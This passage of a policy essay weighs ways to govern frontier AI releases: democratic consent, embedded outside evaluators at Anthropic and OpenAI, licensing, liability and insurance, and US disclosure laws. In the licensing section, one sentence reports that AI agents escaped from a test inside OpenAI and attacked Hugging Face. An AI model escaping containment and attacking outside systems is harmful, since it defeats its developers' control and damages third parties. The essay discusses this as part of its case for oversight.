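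No existing institution could hold such a vote. An American election would cover only about 4% of the people at risk. Children and future generations could not take part.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks on each other all the time. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, and having a conversation might pass on the flu. He concludes that imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, so the argument has to depend on how large the risk is. That is right, but drivers also follow rules that voters can change, and most people who bear the risk of traffic also benefit from it. Requiring democratic consent, as Häggström demands, would bring AI closer to those conditions.

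Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, and a majority that votes to wait takes that chance away from her. The majority can change its mind later, which it couldn't do after an extinction, but she may be dead by then. Because extinction is irreversible, there is good reason to require consent before a release that might kill everyone, but a delay still needs to be justified to the people who will die during it.

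### Evaluators inside the company

Even if voters agreed on a limit, someone would have to judge whether a particular model met it. At present that is mostly the company that wants to release the model. One way to reduce this conflict of interest is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Admitting them was the first step in Amodei's September plan to slow AI, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

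In May 2026, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few participants and questions that were not detailed enough. But outside reviewers did not always control what they published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post.

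Anthropic gave six METR employees much more freedom in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

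OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with METR, Apollo and two other organizations. Apollo gets a team of six for four months. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

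The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate Anthropic for pay, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a company should evaluate it. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects more generally to leaving oversight to companies that profit from the technology.

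The word "evaluated" can describe very different levels of scrutiny, so the nonprofit AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a deep audit can't overcome the limits of testing, which evaluators acknowledge in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank. Thiokol's engineers had excellent access to the booster data, and NASA's managers heard their objections, but the engineers had no power to stop the launch. METR can at least warn the public, but it can't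 stop a release either.

### Licensing and liability

A licensing agency can stop a release, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The classic success came in 1960, when the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

Critics of drug licensing point out that regulators get blamed when an approved drug kills people but seldom when a good drug arrives late, because the people harmed by the delay rarely know the drug could have saved them. Regulators may therefore be more cautious than the harm from each kind of error justifies. Licensing AI would also require expertise that governments mostly lack. Ramos makes this point about an executive order by President Trump, which asks AI companies to let the government examine new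 models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them.

A license for public release might also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI, before any release. For the most capable models, developers would need approval before training or internal use, when there is even less evidence to judge them by.

Liability leaves the decision with the developer but makes her pay for the harm. This gives her a reason to use what she knows about the danger, even if no regulator knows it. Liability works badly for catastrophes because she can't pay more than she has, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue her. If the developer in the release example owns only 200, she risks losing 200 instead of 1,000. If she can only release or abandon, she will release at any *p* below 33%, when the threshold should be about 9%.

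Compulsory insurance would help with large but survivable disasters, since an insurer would charge more for a riskier model. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts also award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still could. But a court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and the developer would pay nothing in advance for a danger that caused no smaller accidents first.

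As of early December 2026, American AI law relies mainly on disclosure. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which has passed. One would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Another would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.
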